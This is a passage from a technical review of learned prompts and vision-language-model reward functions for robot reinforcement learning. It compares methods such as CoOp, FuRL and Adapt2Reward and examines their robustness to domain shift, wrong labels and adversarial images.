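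The researchers measured how close each edited test photo was to a version retouched by a photographer, in decibels (higher is better). Unedited photos scored 16.6. With fixed prompts, the edited photos scored 14.7, worse than no editing. The full method reached 21.6, and leaving out the ranking losses reduced this to 20.9.

A robot could use the same remedy, with frames that wrongly score high going back into training as failures. But the editing network receives gradients through CLIP, so it finds weaknesses in the prompts much faster than an agent would by trial and error. The researchers could also assume that a real well-lit photo should score higher than an edited one, whereas a robot's high-scoring frame may show a real success, so someone has to check it.

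The photo-editing work also tests the single-vector derivation. In *RAVE*, Gaintseva, Benning and Slabaugh (2024) replaced the two prompts with two vectors of 512 numbers, which they trained directly without the text encoder. The edited photos were as good or better, and training was faster. They suspect that a good vector is harder to find when optimising through the encoder. CoOp outperformed a bias added after the encoder, but that comparison used 1,000 classes rather than one task.

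Their second method needs no prompt training at all. It subtracts the average embedding of backlit photos from the average embedding of well-lit ones and scales the result to length 1. If v is this vector and c is the score of the average well-lit photo along it, the loss for an edited photo is

L = (f · v − c)²

The edited photo should match the score of a typical good photo, and scoring higher also counts as an error. With a reward of this form, an agent would gain nothing by pushing the score past that of real successes, but an image that matched their score without showing a success could still be rewarded. The method converged up to 25 times faster than the versions with learned prompts or vectors.

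### FuRL

Robotics researchers have more often trained small networks placed after the encoders. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, first examined how an untuned score affects an agent, using LIV in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In a door-opening task, the agent moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. They also compared 50 attempts by an expert with 50 by a half-trained policy that never succeeded. The scores overlapped heavily, and some failed states scored at least as high as the expert's success.

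FuRL leaves both of LIV's encoders frozen and adds a projection head to each, with layers of 256 and 64 units. The learned score is the cosine similarity between the two heads' outputs. Each run trains on one task with one instruction, so the text head always receives the same input, and its output is in effect a single learned vector of 64 numbers. The image head receives a new input at every frame and can transform it nonlinearly. FuRL can therefore represent rewards that no prompt for a frozen CLIP could, and its results don't show what training only the text side would achieve.

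Training the heads uses ranking losses with a margin of 0.1:

1. Frames from successful attempts should score higher than frames from failed attempts.
2. Within a successful attempt, each frame should score higher than the one ten steps earlier.
3. Before the first success, failed frames are all the program has. It ranks them by how close their image embeddings are to that of a goal image, a picture of the finished task.

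The first rule is crude because successful and failed attempts begin with nearly identical frames, and a reward based on the image cannot score one group of identical frames above another.

The first two rules need at least one success, which an agent with a misleading reward may never reach. Fu and colleagues therefore add a second agent that trains only on the true reward. At the start of each episode, the program picks a number of steps between 50 and 200, and the two agents take turns of that length. They learn from each other's experience, so the second agent can help the first when it gets stuck. This relay exploration stops once the agents have collected 2,500 frames from successful attempts.

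FuRL also needs a sparse true reward, both to sort attempts into successes and failures and to train the agents. The agent's total reward is

r = r_true − 1 + 0.05 · r_learned

where r_true is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The learned part can contribute only between −0.05 and 0.05 per step. The worst false positive therefore earns −0.95, while a real success earns at least −0.05. A wrong score can delay the discovery of the real goal, but it can't make failure pay better than success. A reward that consists only of a learned prompt's score has no such protection.

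Fu and colleagues ran ten Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task and a million steps per run. The agents received object positions as numbers, and only the reward used images. The goal position stayed fixed in these runs.

| What the agent trains on | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Untuned VLM score alone | 0% |
| True reward alone | 37% |
| True reward and untuned LIV score | 28% |
| True reward and LIV score through random, untrained heads | 24% |
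| True reward, untuned LIV score and relay exploration | 54% |
| FuRL without the goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Rocamonde and colleagues' method, which had taught a humanoid to kneel, solved none of these tasks, with or without its goal-baseline correction. Adding the untuned LIV score to the true reward gave worse results than using the true reward alone. Passing that score through random heads, which scrambles the match between text and image, lowered the average by only four more points, so the match can't have been helping much.

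More than half of the improvement from 28% to 76% came from relay exploration. Training the heads added 16 points, and the goal image added another 6, or three more successful runs out of 50. Without relay exploration, FuRL failed completely at pressing a button and opening a door because it never collected the successes that its heads needed. No method solved the two tasks that required picking up an object and then placing or inserting it.

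The advantage was smaller when the goal position changed between attempts. FuRL succeeded in 64.6% of these attempts, against 57.4% for relay exploration with the untuned score and 49.8% for the true reward alone. The success rate for pushing a puck to its goal fell from 80% to 6%. The arm sometimes hid the puck or the goal from the camera, and it is hard to judge progress towards a goal from an image that doesn't show it.

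FuRL also worked with ordinary CLIP instead of LIV, raising the average from 38% to 70%, though this comparison again combines the effects of relay exploration and trained heads. A version without pretrained VLM features did worse than FuRL but better than the true reward alone, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the VLM's pretraining.

In a test on two tasks, a detailed instruction such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" led to faster learning than a short one, and the meaningless text "None" usually did poorly. This is a little surprising, because a trained text head can turn any fixed input into any vector. Fu and colleagues think better wording gives a more accurate score before the first success, when the agent needs guidance most.

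The heads learn from one task at a time, and Fu and colleagues leave joint training on several tasks to future work. The method also depends on early successes, which limits where it works. *MVR* (2026) tested FuRL on simulated humanoid tasks, and FuRL's returns were far below those of MVR's own method, probably because successful attempts were too rare to train on. The altered update schedule used for FuRL in those tests may also have contributed. On Meta-World, the two methods performed almost equally well.

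In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that both the LIV and FuRL scores stayed below zero throughout an expert's button press. Ranking losses fix only the differences between scores, so negative scores needn't mislead an agent, but nobody can choose a success threshold in advance. Their method records the scores during the first 10,000 steps, sets a threshold from them, and suppresses rewards below it. Without the threshold, performance on the button task collapsed partway through training. The method also fine-tunes the image encoder and divides each task into written stages, each with a goal image. With all of these additions, their agents learned faster than FuRL's on eight Meta-World tasks and succeeded more often.

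### Tuning the encoders as well

*CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) keeps the written descriptions and fine-tunes CLIP to match them. It divides a task into stages, such as "reach drawer handle", "hook drawer handle", "pull the drawer" and "drawer is opened". CLIP receives the images from before and after an action, and the description with the highest cosine similarity is selected. The reward is that stage's number divided by the number of stages, so "pull the drawer" gives a reward of 3/4. Unwanted motions have a separate class with a reward of zero. As in CoOp, the descriptions' scores matter only relative to each other.

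On six Meta-World tasks, agents trained with this reward did better than agents trained with the simulator's standard hand-written reward or with a reward from a CLIP model fine-tuned to match single images with a description of the goal. In some cases, classification errors still made the image-based reward much worse than a version that read positions from the simulator. Each task also required 100,000 labelled image pairs, some of them from policies that had already learned the task, which would be hard to collect outside a simulator.

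LIV can also continue training on videos from the robot's own surroundings, which changes both encoders. One part of its loss is CLIP's, which matches the last frame of each video with the video's description. The other part uses the last frame as an image of the goal and trains the scores of neighbouring frames as if each step before the goal had a reward of -1, so that scores rise steadily towards the end. Ma and colleagues measured how often a planner succeeded when it chose its actions by the resulting reward.

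| Reward model | Franka Kitchen | Meta-World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, unmodified | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV, unmodified | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Franka Kitchen is a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. In both environments, the loss that used whole videos helped considerably more than the one that used only last frames. After fine-tuning with CLIP's loss, the last frame matched its description almost perfectly, but the scores of earlier frames rose and fell unevenly. A prompt trained only on pictures of finished tasks couldn't damage the frozen image encoder, but it would have a similar weakness because nothing in its training would make the score rise as the task progresses.

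Recent reward models mostly train a network that takes both the instruction and the images as input, instead of changing the prompt. *ReWiND* (2025) keeps its image and language encoders frozen and trains a small Transformer to predict progress, using rewound videos of successful attempts as artificial failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) also freezes its encoders but trains only on successful examples. It learns to predict how the image embedding should change next, and rewards changes that match the prediction in direction and size. *ProgressFlip* (2026) compares two frames under an instruction and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for how far the task has moved forwards or backwards. Unlike a single fixed vector, these networks can value the same visual change differently depending on the instruction or on what came before.

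Training may no longer be necessary for the simpler problem of telling success from failure. *TOPReward* (2026) computes a score from the probabilities that an unmodified VLM assigns to its possible answers. The method combines several written prompts and uses no success labels. On a test set of 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the trained success detector in Robometer.

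## Learned failure prompts in a robot reward model

Datasets of captioned human videos contain thousands of clips of people opening and closing things, but few of people trying and failing. A video-language model, a VLM that takes a short clip instead of a single image, can learn from these datasets to distinguish "opening a drawer" from "closing a drawer". But when the task is to close the drawer, it may still give a high score to a robot that pushes the drawer only halfway in, or shuts it and then pulls it open again. *Adapt2Reward* addresses this with learned prompts that represent ways of failing. These learned vectors supplement the written instruction, which still names the task.

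Newer reward models have the same weakness. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them, including one built on GPT-5, with people's judgements of real robot attempts. On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better in 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool-use tasks, they agreed in 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate, and two of the models kept raising the robot's score.

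### From failed videos to prompts

The method needs robot videos labelled as successes or failures. In the main experiments, the researchers collected 280 of each per task in a simulator, whose true reward supplied the labels. Some failures came from random movements and others from agents trained on the true reward, which often came close to succeeding. Training then turns the failures into prompts:

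1. The video encoder converts each failed video of a task into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts these vectors by direction into K = 3 groups. It repeats this after every pass over the data, because the encoder keeps changing.
3. Each group has its own failure prompt, two learned vectors that go in front of the word vectors of the task's text.
4. The text encoder converts each prompt and task text into an embedding, so every task has one ordinary text embedding and three failure embeddings.

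For closing a drawer, one group mostly contained videos in which the arm wandered without touching the drawer. In another, the robot closed the drawer and then reopened it, and in the third, it lined up with the drawer but didn't finish closing it. The researchers didn't specify these patterns in advance. They described them after inspecting the groups.

### The loss

Let v be the embedding of a successful video and t the embedding of its task text. Let t₁, t₂, … be all the task texts in the same training batch, and n₁ to n_K the failure embeddings for this task. All have length 1. In simplified form, the loss for the video is

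L_success = −log [ exp(v · t/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(v · tⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(v · nₖ/τ)) ]

Without the last sum, this would be a contrastive loss like CLIP's, with videos in place of images. The last sum adds K wrong answers that contain the right task name, so recognising a drawer is no longer enough to pick the right answer.

For a failed video from group c, the correct answer is that group's failure embedding, and the plain task text becomes a wrong answer:

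L_failure = −log [ exp(v · n_c/τ) / (exp(v · t/τ) + Σₖ exp(v · nₖ/τ)) ]

The paper omits the negative logarithm from both fractions, presumably by mistake, because minimising them as printed would push each video away from its correct text.

As with CoOp's loss, training pushes v away from each wrong answer in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Once the plain task text's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the push away from it is ten times weaker. The loss therefore lowers a failure's score until the video clearly fits a failure prompt better than the task text, and has little effect after that.

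A third loss, weighted equally, draws together the embeddings of videos of the same task, whether a person or a robot performs it.

### The prompts shape training but not the reward formula

CoOp freezes all of CLIP, whereas Adapt2Reward freezes only the text encoder. Along with the failure prompts, training adjusts the rest of the model, including the vision encoder and a small network that combines the frames of a clip, according to the appendix of *Adapt2Reward*. The failure prompts start from random values and have a learning rate 200 times higher than that of the other weights. Because training can change how the model encodes video, the model can learn to separate situations it originally confused.

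When the robot chooses its actions, Adapt2Reward computes the reward as the similarity between a video and the task instruction, without using the failure prompts. (An earlier passage of the paper describes the reward as the output of a further network that combines video and text, but the only text that network receives is the task description.) The failure prompts affect the reward only by changing the video encoder during training, so a user could delete them afterward. Handwritten negative prompts, such as those of Baumli and colleagues, are used to compute the reward. Adapt2Reward's failure prompts are also specific to each task, so a task without failed robot videos has none.

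A diagram of the method shows an extra marker for robot videos in front of the task name. The paper mentions "domain-specific prompt learning" but doesn't describe how this marker is trained or whether it stays in place when the reward is computed. Apart from any effect of the marker, the frozen encoder gives "closing drawer" the same output before and after training.

### Four tasks without robot examples

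The main test used a simulated arm at a table with a drawer, a faucet, a cup and a coffee machine. The robot's training videos showed three tasks: opening the drawer, pushing the cup from right to left, and poking the cup so lightly that it barely moved. The researchers tested four others: closing the drawer, pushing the cup from left to right, moving the cup away from the camera, and moving the faucet handle. They also added videos of people from Something-Something, a dataset of 220,837 clips of 174 simple actions. The first three human tasks matched the robot's training tasks, and the others matched neither the training tasks nor the test tasks.

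This test used the reward to plan actions rather than to train an agent by reinforcement learning. A planner drew 300 random action sequences, a video-prediction network predicted the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose predicted video scored highest. Choosing the best of 300 sequences optimizes the reward less strongly than millions of training steps would, so there is less opportunity for reward hacking.

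The comparison included LIV and two older methods, DVD and Concept2Robot. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) introduced DVD, which judges whether a robot's video shows the same task as a human's video. Concept2Robot uses the score of a classifier trained on the 174 human actions. The table gives average success rates in percent.

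| Reward | Robot videos only | + 3 human tasks | + 6 human tasks | + 9 human tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVD | 19.00 | 28.25 | 31.92 | 40.08 |
| LIV | 27.58 | 36.33 | 38.83 | 39.00 |
| Adapt2Reward | 29.92 | 44.67 | 69.33 | 67.00 |

Random actions succeeded 15.25% of the time, and Concept2Robot, without any robot videos, reached 33.75%.

With robot videos alone, Adapt2Reward did barely better than LIV and worse than Concept2Robot, even though it had failure videos and they did not. Adding human videos of six tasks raised its success rate by 39 points, compared with 11 for LIV and 13 for DVD. The researchers suggest that human videos reduce overfitting and preserve what the model already knew. Any benefit the failure prompts bring to new tasks evidently depends on having varied human videos as well.

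The "unseen" tasks were new to the model as robot tasks, but their descriptions probably weren't. The underlying model, Singularity, had apparently already been trained on Something-Something, which includes closing things and pushing them from left to right. DVD had a similar advantage, because its video encoder had also been trained on the whole dataset.

The baselines may be weaker than they could have been. Chen and colleagues reported that DVD reached 44.11% with six human tasks and 55.11% with nine. They tested only three target tasks and used a planner that chose actions in three stages, looking at the scene again before each stage. *Adapt2Reward* chose the whole sequence of actions at once and used a different video-prediction network. DVD and LIV also trained only on successful videos, and LIV scores single images, which show little about which way a cup has moved.

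The success criteria were also lenient. The drawer started 0.07 units open and counted as closed if it ended less than 0.05 units open. If zero means fully shut, a drawer could pass while still about 70% as open as it was at the start, so the test hardly measures whether the reward detects a drawer that is only partly closed.

### How much of the gain the prompts can claim

The most relevant ablation compared the method without failure videos, with failure videos and binary cross-entropy, and with failure videos and failure prompts. Adding failure videos improved success substantially, and failure prompts improved it more than binary cross-entropy did. *Adapt2Reward* presents the results in a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the videos and how much from the prompts.

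The researchers argue that binary cross-entropy makes the model overconfident, so that it favours the successes in its training set and scores everything else low. On an unseen task, their model trained this way nevertheless gave high rewards to some failed attempts. The formula they print suggests a further reason for its weakness. It turns the cosine similarity directly into a probability,

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · t))

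Because the cosine lies between −1 and 1, p lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a failure with a cosine of −1 gets a 27% probability of success, so the loss keeps pushing it away from the task text. If the code follows this formula, a scale factor like the 1/τ in the contrastive losses might have made binary cross-entropy more competitive.

The length of the failure prompts mattered. With six human tasks, success on the four new tasks was 60.75% with one learned vector per prompt, 69.33% with two and 63.25% with four. The headline result uses two vectors, the length that did best on the test tasks themselves, so it is probably slightly too high. Even the worst length beat LIV by 22 points. The number of groups, K, made little difference, which is some reason to doubt that sorting failures finely is important.

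The researchers put Adapt2Reward's encoder into DVD to check whether a better vision encoder explained the gain. DVD performed worse, so the encoder doesn't improve every method, but it could still help one trained with contrastive losses.

Comparing the learned vectors with a written failure description, such as "failing to close the drawer", would have shown whether the vectors have to be learned. Tian and colleagues tested something related on their GPT-5 reward model. Adding short written summaries of typical failures to the model's instructions hardly improved its agreement with people. Adding videos of those failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed frame-by-frame scores for a failed attempt, which brought a gain of about 10%. The model learned from examples in its input, without any change to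 its weights, so the result may not carry over to learned vectors, but it suggests that written descriptions of failure convey less than videos of it.

Failure videos can also help without any learned prompts. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, fine-tuned Robometer on failures from four sources and used the fine-tuned versions to train a real robot on three tasks. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning data also included successful demonstrations, so the failures may not account for all of the improvement.

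One of the four sources was people acting out failures with their own hands, which needs no robot and supplies the failures that ordinary human video datasets lack. These failures were competitive with those an operator produced by guiding the robot arm, and they were much easier to collect. But adding more failures didn't always help. On recorded attempts, Robometer improved when trained on ten of a robot policy's own attempts per task and became worse than the original model with twenty, although the larger dataset also meant longer training. Adapt2Reward used far more data, and its performance rose considerably between 100 and 560 robot videos but only slightly between 560 and 1,000.

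*RoboReward* makes failures from successful videos instead of collecting them. It rewrites the instruction so that the video no longer fulfils it, or cuts the video off early, and a VLM checks the results. Cutting off a video of a closing drawer produces the incomplete closure that human datasets lack, but cutting can't produce footage of a robot losing its grip or knocking something over. Tian and colleagues make a similar objection to failures built from successful attempts in general.

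### Changed scenes and 68 tasks

The researchers also tested Adapt2Reward on the four target tasks after training it on robot videos of those tasks. They first changed the colours in the simulated scene, then changed the camera angle as well, and finally rearranged the objects too. Averaged over the original scene and the three altered ones, Adapt2Reward's success rate was more than 28 points above that of the best competing method. The planner's video-prediction network had trained in each altered scene, so the changes were new only to the reward model.

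A larger experiment did use reinforcement learning, on 68 tasks in another simulator. The researchers had human videos for all the tasks but robot videos for only 12, with 500 successes and 500 failures for each of the 12. On most tasks, agents trained with Adapt2Reward did as well as or better than agents trained with a handwritten reward. The handwritten reward was binary and gave no credit for getting close, which the researchers think explains the difference.

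Adapt2Reward also beat Concept2Robot on most of the tasks, notably dropping a box onto a book and pushing a box off a book. The researchers attribute this to Adapt2Reward's training texts, which named the objects, whereas Concept2Robot's templates had "[Something]" in place of each object. If they are right, part of the advantage comes from naming the objects in ordinary words.

The researchers changed the camera angle or added distracting objects in eight comparisons. The table shows success rates in percent before and after each change.

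| Change | Task | Concept2Robot | Adapt2Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera angle | Push box from left to right | 91 → 86 | 86 → 91 |
| Camera angle | Push box onto book | 91 → 54 | 93 → 81 |
| Camera angle | Move book up | 95 → 89 | 99 → 97 |
| Camera angle | Move book down | 100 → 95 | 100 → 100 |
| Distractors | Push box from left to right | 91 → 37 | 86 → 66 |
| Distractors | Push box onto book | 91 → 39 | 93 → 61 |
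| Distractors | Move box away from another box | 97 → 53 | 97 → 99 |
| Distractors | Move box closer to another box | 90 → 71 | 87 → 91 |

The two rewards worked about equally well in the original scene, so the gap in the altered scenes reflects robustness rather than general ability. Adapt2Reward still dropped 20 and 32 points on the two pushing tasks when distractors were added. With unfamiliar objects, the largest difference was in pushing a cup onto a book, where Adapt2Reward reached 70% and Concept2Robot 18%. Concept2Robot wasn't trained on any robot videos, and the researchers didn't run these tests on a version of Adapt2Reward without failure prompts, so Adapt2Reward's extra robustness may come from the robot videos alone.

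## Robustness to changed images, viewpoints and labels

Adapt2Reward held up better than Concept2Robot when the camera moved, but its training changed the video encoder as well as adding prompts. A learned prompt for a frozen CLIP changes only the text embedding. Whether that makes a model more robust depends on what varies: the wording, the look of the images (domain shift), the accuracy of the training labels, or pixels altered to fool the model.

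### Training examples in place of words

With a learned context, somebody still has to choose the class or task name, but training determines the rest of the prompt. The result depends on the training images, the starting values and the random seed that controls the chance elements of training, whereas a written sentence always produces the same text embedding.

Starting values made little difference to CoOp's average accuracy, but the training set can matter more. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained prompts on four different sets of 16 images per class, with half of the labels wrong. Accuracy was 73.13 ± 3.76% on pet breeds, 64.30 ± 2.58% on dishes and 60.93 ± 0.94% on human actions. Linear probes were less accurate on all three but varied by less than one point on pets and dishes. The spread would probably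 be smaller with correct labels. Still, three or four points is nearly as large as the effect of adding "a" to a written prompt on Caltech101.

One remedy is to train several prompts from different seeds and average their predictions, as Wu and colleagues did with four prompts in a later experiment. This multiplies the training time but needs no extra labels.

### Sketches, paintings and new backgrounds

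To test CoOp under domain shift, Zhou and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photos and tested it on four other image sets showing the same classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photos collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A contains real photos on which earlier classifiers fail, and ImageNet-R contains artworks such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The table shows percentage accuracy with the ViT-B/16 image encoder.

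| Test images | Written prompt | CoOp, 4 vectors | CoOp, 16 vectors | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 71.73 | 71.92 | 65.85 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.83 | 64.56 | 64.18 | 56.26 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.15 | 47.89 | 46.71 | 34.77 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.77 | 49.93 | 48.41 | 35.68 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.96 | 75.14 | 74.32 | 58.43 |

The four-vector prompt beat the written one on every set. This surprised Zhou and colleagues, because a model trained on one kind of image often learns shortcuts that fail on others. The linear probe did show this weakness, scoring less than one point below the written prompt on ImageNet but more than 11 points below it on sketches.

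CoOp's advantage over the written prompt shrank from 5 points on ImageNet to 3.7 on the new photos and between 1.2 and 2.2 on the other three sets. With smaller image encoders it sometimes disappeared. Across four encoders and four shifted sets, the four-vector prompt beat the written one in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the 16-vector prompt beat it in 11. The 16-vector prompt's five losses were all on sketches or ImageNet-R and ranged from 0.38 to 1.54 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shorter learned prompts overfit less.

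The written prompt was also at a disadvantage because it was "a photo of a [CLASS]." throughout, even for drawings and sculptures. A user who knew that the test images were drawings could have written "a sketch of a [CLASS]." without training anything, and this comparison doesn't show how CoOp would have done against that prompt.

Another benchmark, DOSCO-2k, changes the context in which things appear. It has seven datasets, and a network trained to recognise places detects the changes in context. Each method had 1,600 training and 400 validation images per dataset.

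| Image encoder | Written prompt | CoOp | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 64.7 | +3.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 68.5 | +5.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8 | 68.1 | +5.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 73.3 | +6.1 |

CoCoOp, a variant that adjusts the prompt to each image, averaged within a point of CoOp. The largest gains were on human actions, where CoOp raised ViT-B/16 from 66.1% to 78.2%. But CoOp had trained on labelled images of these classes, while the written prompt had used none. The results therefore show that what CoOp learns about a set of classes still helps when the background changes, but not that a learned prompt is less affected by the change than a written one.

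For a reward, the effect of a shift depends on its form. Suppose a new camera adds the same vector c to every image embedding. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the reward changes from w · f to

w · (f + c) = w · f + w · c

If a camera change shifts every frame's score by the same amount, the ranking of frames stays the same, although a success threshold chosen with the old camera may no longer work. Moving the camera to the other side of the table could do more damage, because it may change the direction in which the image embedding moves as the drawer opens. A text embedding fitted to the old direction can then reward the wrong frames. None of the four ImageNet test sets isolates a change of viewpoint.

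### Wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues concluded from CoOp's poor result on Food101 that the method is sensitive to wrong labels, though the unusually intense colours of the training photos may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong ones and concluded that CoOp is fairly robust to them. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, CoOp's accuracy fell from 73.12% with the original labels to 60.93% with half of them wrong. When they instead fine-tuned the whole text encoder, accuracy fell from 73.74% to 37.88%.

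Wu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the fixed class name. When training could change the class-name vectors as well as the context, accuracy with half the labels wrong was only 40.42%. This makes sense because a shared context moves every class's embedding at once, so the effects of random errors partly cancel. They also measured the gradients and found that mislabelled images contributed less, relative to correctly labelled ones, in prompt tuning than in a linear probe.

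The size of CoOp's advantage over linear classifiers is less certain, because Wu and colleagues report 31.07% for a linear classifier on UCF101 in one comparison and 54.05% in another, both at a 50% error rate.

In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) found CoOp much more fragile than Wu and colleagues did. Both groups used a ResNet-50, 16 context vectors and 16 images per class, but Wu's group made 50 passes over the training images and Pan's made 200. The table shows percentage accuracy on UCF101, where the written prompt scores 61.46%.

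| Wrong labels | CoOp, 50 passes | CoOp, 200 passes | CoOp with GCE loss, 200 passes | NLPrompt, 200 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 68.73 | 69.03 | 74.00 | 74.83 |
| 25% | 67.66 | 63.40 | 73.63 | 73.40 |
| 50% | 60.93 | 49.73 | 69.37 | 70.33 |
| 75% | – | 26.30 | 57.07 | 60.53 |

The two CoOp columns agree when few labels are wrong and diverge as errors increase, as one would expect if longer training lets the prompt memorise the wrong labels. The Food101 results also fit this pattern. With the dataset's original labels, CoOp scored 74.67% after 200 passes in the original experiment and 76.99% after 50 passes, close to the written prompt's 77.31%. Neither group varied only the number of passes, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

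Even with short training, a prompt learned when half the labels were wrong did slightly worse on UCF101 than a written prompt, which needs no labels. On pet breeds, CoOp did worse than the written prompt with only 12.5% of labels wrong. CoOp is more robust to wrong labels than other ways of training on the same images, but this does not show that it is safe to use with carelessly labelled data.

A different loss removes much of the problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an image's label. With cross-entropy, the image pulls on its labelled class with a strength proportional to 1 − p. A mislabelled image with p = 0.01 therefore pulls with strength 0.99, about twice as hard as a correctly labelled one with p = 0.5. Wu and colleagues recommend generalised cross-entropy (GCE),

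L = (1 − p^q) / q

with q = 0.7, which multiplies the pull by p^q. The mislabelled image's pull drops to about 0.04, while the correct one's is still 0.31. Mean absolute error, the case q = 1, suppresses unlikely labels even more strongly. It also neglects images that are correctly labelled but difficult, so it does worse when most labels are right. On flower species, Pan and colleagues measured 88.47% for mean absolute error and 92.71% for cross-entropy with 10% wrong labels, but 80.87% and 57.61% with 70% wrong.

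NLPrompt assigns each training image to a class by comparing it with CLIP's text embeddings, while requiring every class to receive the same number of images. It then trains on the image with cross-entropy if the assignment matches the label, and with mean absolute error otherwise. On Food101N, a set of food photos with naturally occurring label errors, NLPrompt reached 76.46% accuracy, compared with 69.50% for CoOp and 71.32% for GCE alone. Sorting the images therefore helped considerably on Food101N, but it added little on UCF101 at low error rates.

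Prompts can also be trained on labels from CLIP itself, without human labels. Wu and colleagues used CLIP with a written prompt to label images, chose 16 per class at random and trained on them with GCE. Accuracy rose from 61.46% to 67.12% on UCF101 but fell by a percentage point on aircraft types.

The same error rates can do more harm to a reward. With 101 classes and half of the labels wrong at random, the correct label is still 100 times as common as any particular wrong one. With only "success" and "failure", labels that are wrong half the time at random carry no information. People's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern, such as marking near misses as successes. When Pan and colleagues gave all the mislabelled images of a class the same wrong label, CoOp's accuracy on UCF101 at a 50% error rate fell to 34.43%, and NLPrompt's to 65.97%. A prompt for one task also lacks the many fixed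 class names that helped CoOp tolerate wrong labels.

### Images altered on purpose

Changes too small for a person to notice can make CLIP misclassify an image. An attacker who has the model's weights looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while altering no pixel by more than a limit ε:

maximise L(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Adversarial attacks are commonly limited to changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the full brightness range. Few people would attack a robot's camera this way, but an agent in training also searches for inputs that score well. Its search is much weaker because it doesn't have the reward model's gradients and can only produce images of states it can reach.

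The wording of a prompt has a small effect on how well a model resists adversarial attacks. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) used a CLIP image encoder already trained to resist such attacks. Averaged over 11 datasets, it classified 10.55% of attacked images correctly with "this is a photo of a [CLASS]" and 8.53% with meaningless strings of letters before the class name. Training a single context vector on attacked images helped far more, adding 8.5 points on attacked images and 13 points on ordinary ones compared with written prompts.

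*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs less computation. It attacks each training image once, stores the resulting embeddings and trains 32 context vectors to classify them. On UCF101 with ViT-B/16, accuracy under attack rose from 9.1% to 27.2%. CoOp, trained on ordinary images, was much less accurate under attack, although slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Learning a prompt therefore doesn't make a model robust to attacks unless the training images include attacked ones.

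The attacker in that study did not know the learned prompt. Li and colleagues found that attacks are almost always strongest when the attacker uses the same prompt as the target model, so the 27.2% probably overstates robustness. A stronger standard attack aimed at the match between image and text reduced written prompts to 0% on all eight datasets, and learned prompts to between about 3% and 30%. A reinforcement-learning agent resembles an attacker who uses the target model's prompt in one respect, since it learns from scores produced with the prompt it is optimising against.

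Training prompts to be robust on some classes can also make them more vulnerable on others. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, trained prompts on half of each dataset's classes (the base classes) and tested them on both that half and the rest (the new classes). The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each method classified correctly, averaged over 11 datasets.

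| Prompt | Base classes | New classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | 14.62 | 16.14 |
| Learned from attacked images | 27.40 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 27.48 | 15.65 |

ADAPT, the paper's own method, trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up shortcuts that work only on the base classes, and pushes the main prompt's average text embedding to be at right angles to a decoy's. It also penalises the main prompt for moving far from the written prompt's text embeddings. This penalty mattered most. Accuracy on attacked images of new classes was 12.54% without it and 13.16% without the right-angle term. On new classes, the full method came close to the written prompt but did not match it. A version that also learned prompts for the image encoder reached 17.76%.

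In *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) improve resistance to attacks by searching for actual words instead of training vectors, which keeps the prompt readable.

### When the camera changes

Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, found that altering the test images lowered a model's accuracy much more than rewording the question. Luo fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, a VLM that answers questions about images, to judge whether a robot arm had swept a green cloth to the left side of a table. With 25 training attempts, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on successes and on failures, was 95%. Balanced accuracy was 94% when Luo rephrased the question in eight ways, but 75% when Luo altered the test images with changes such as rotation, cropping, blur, different brightness and added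 shapes.

On altered images, the detector missed 51% of successes but never classified a failure as a success. For an agent in training, missed successes are less harmful than false ones, though a reward that misses half of all successes would slow learning.

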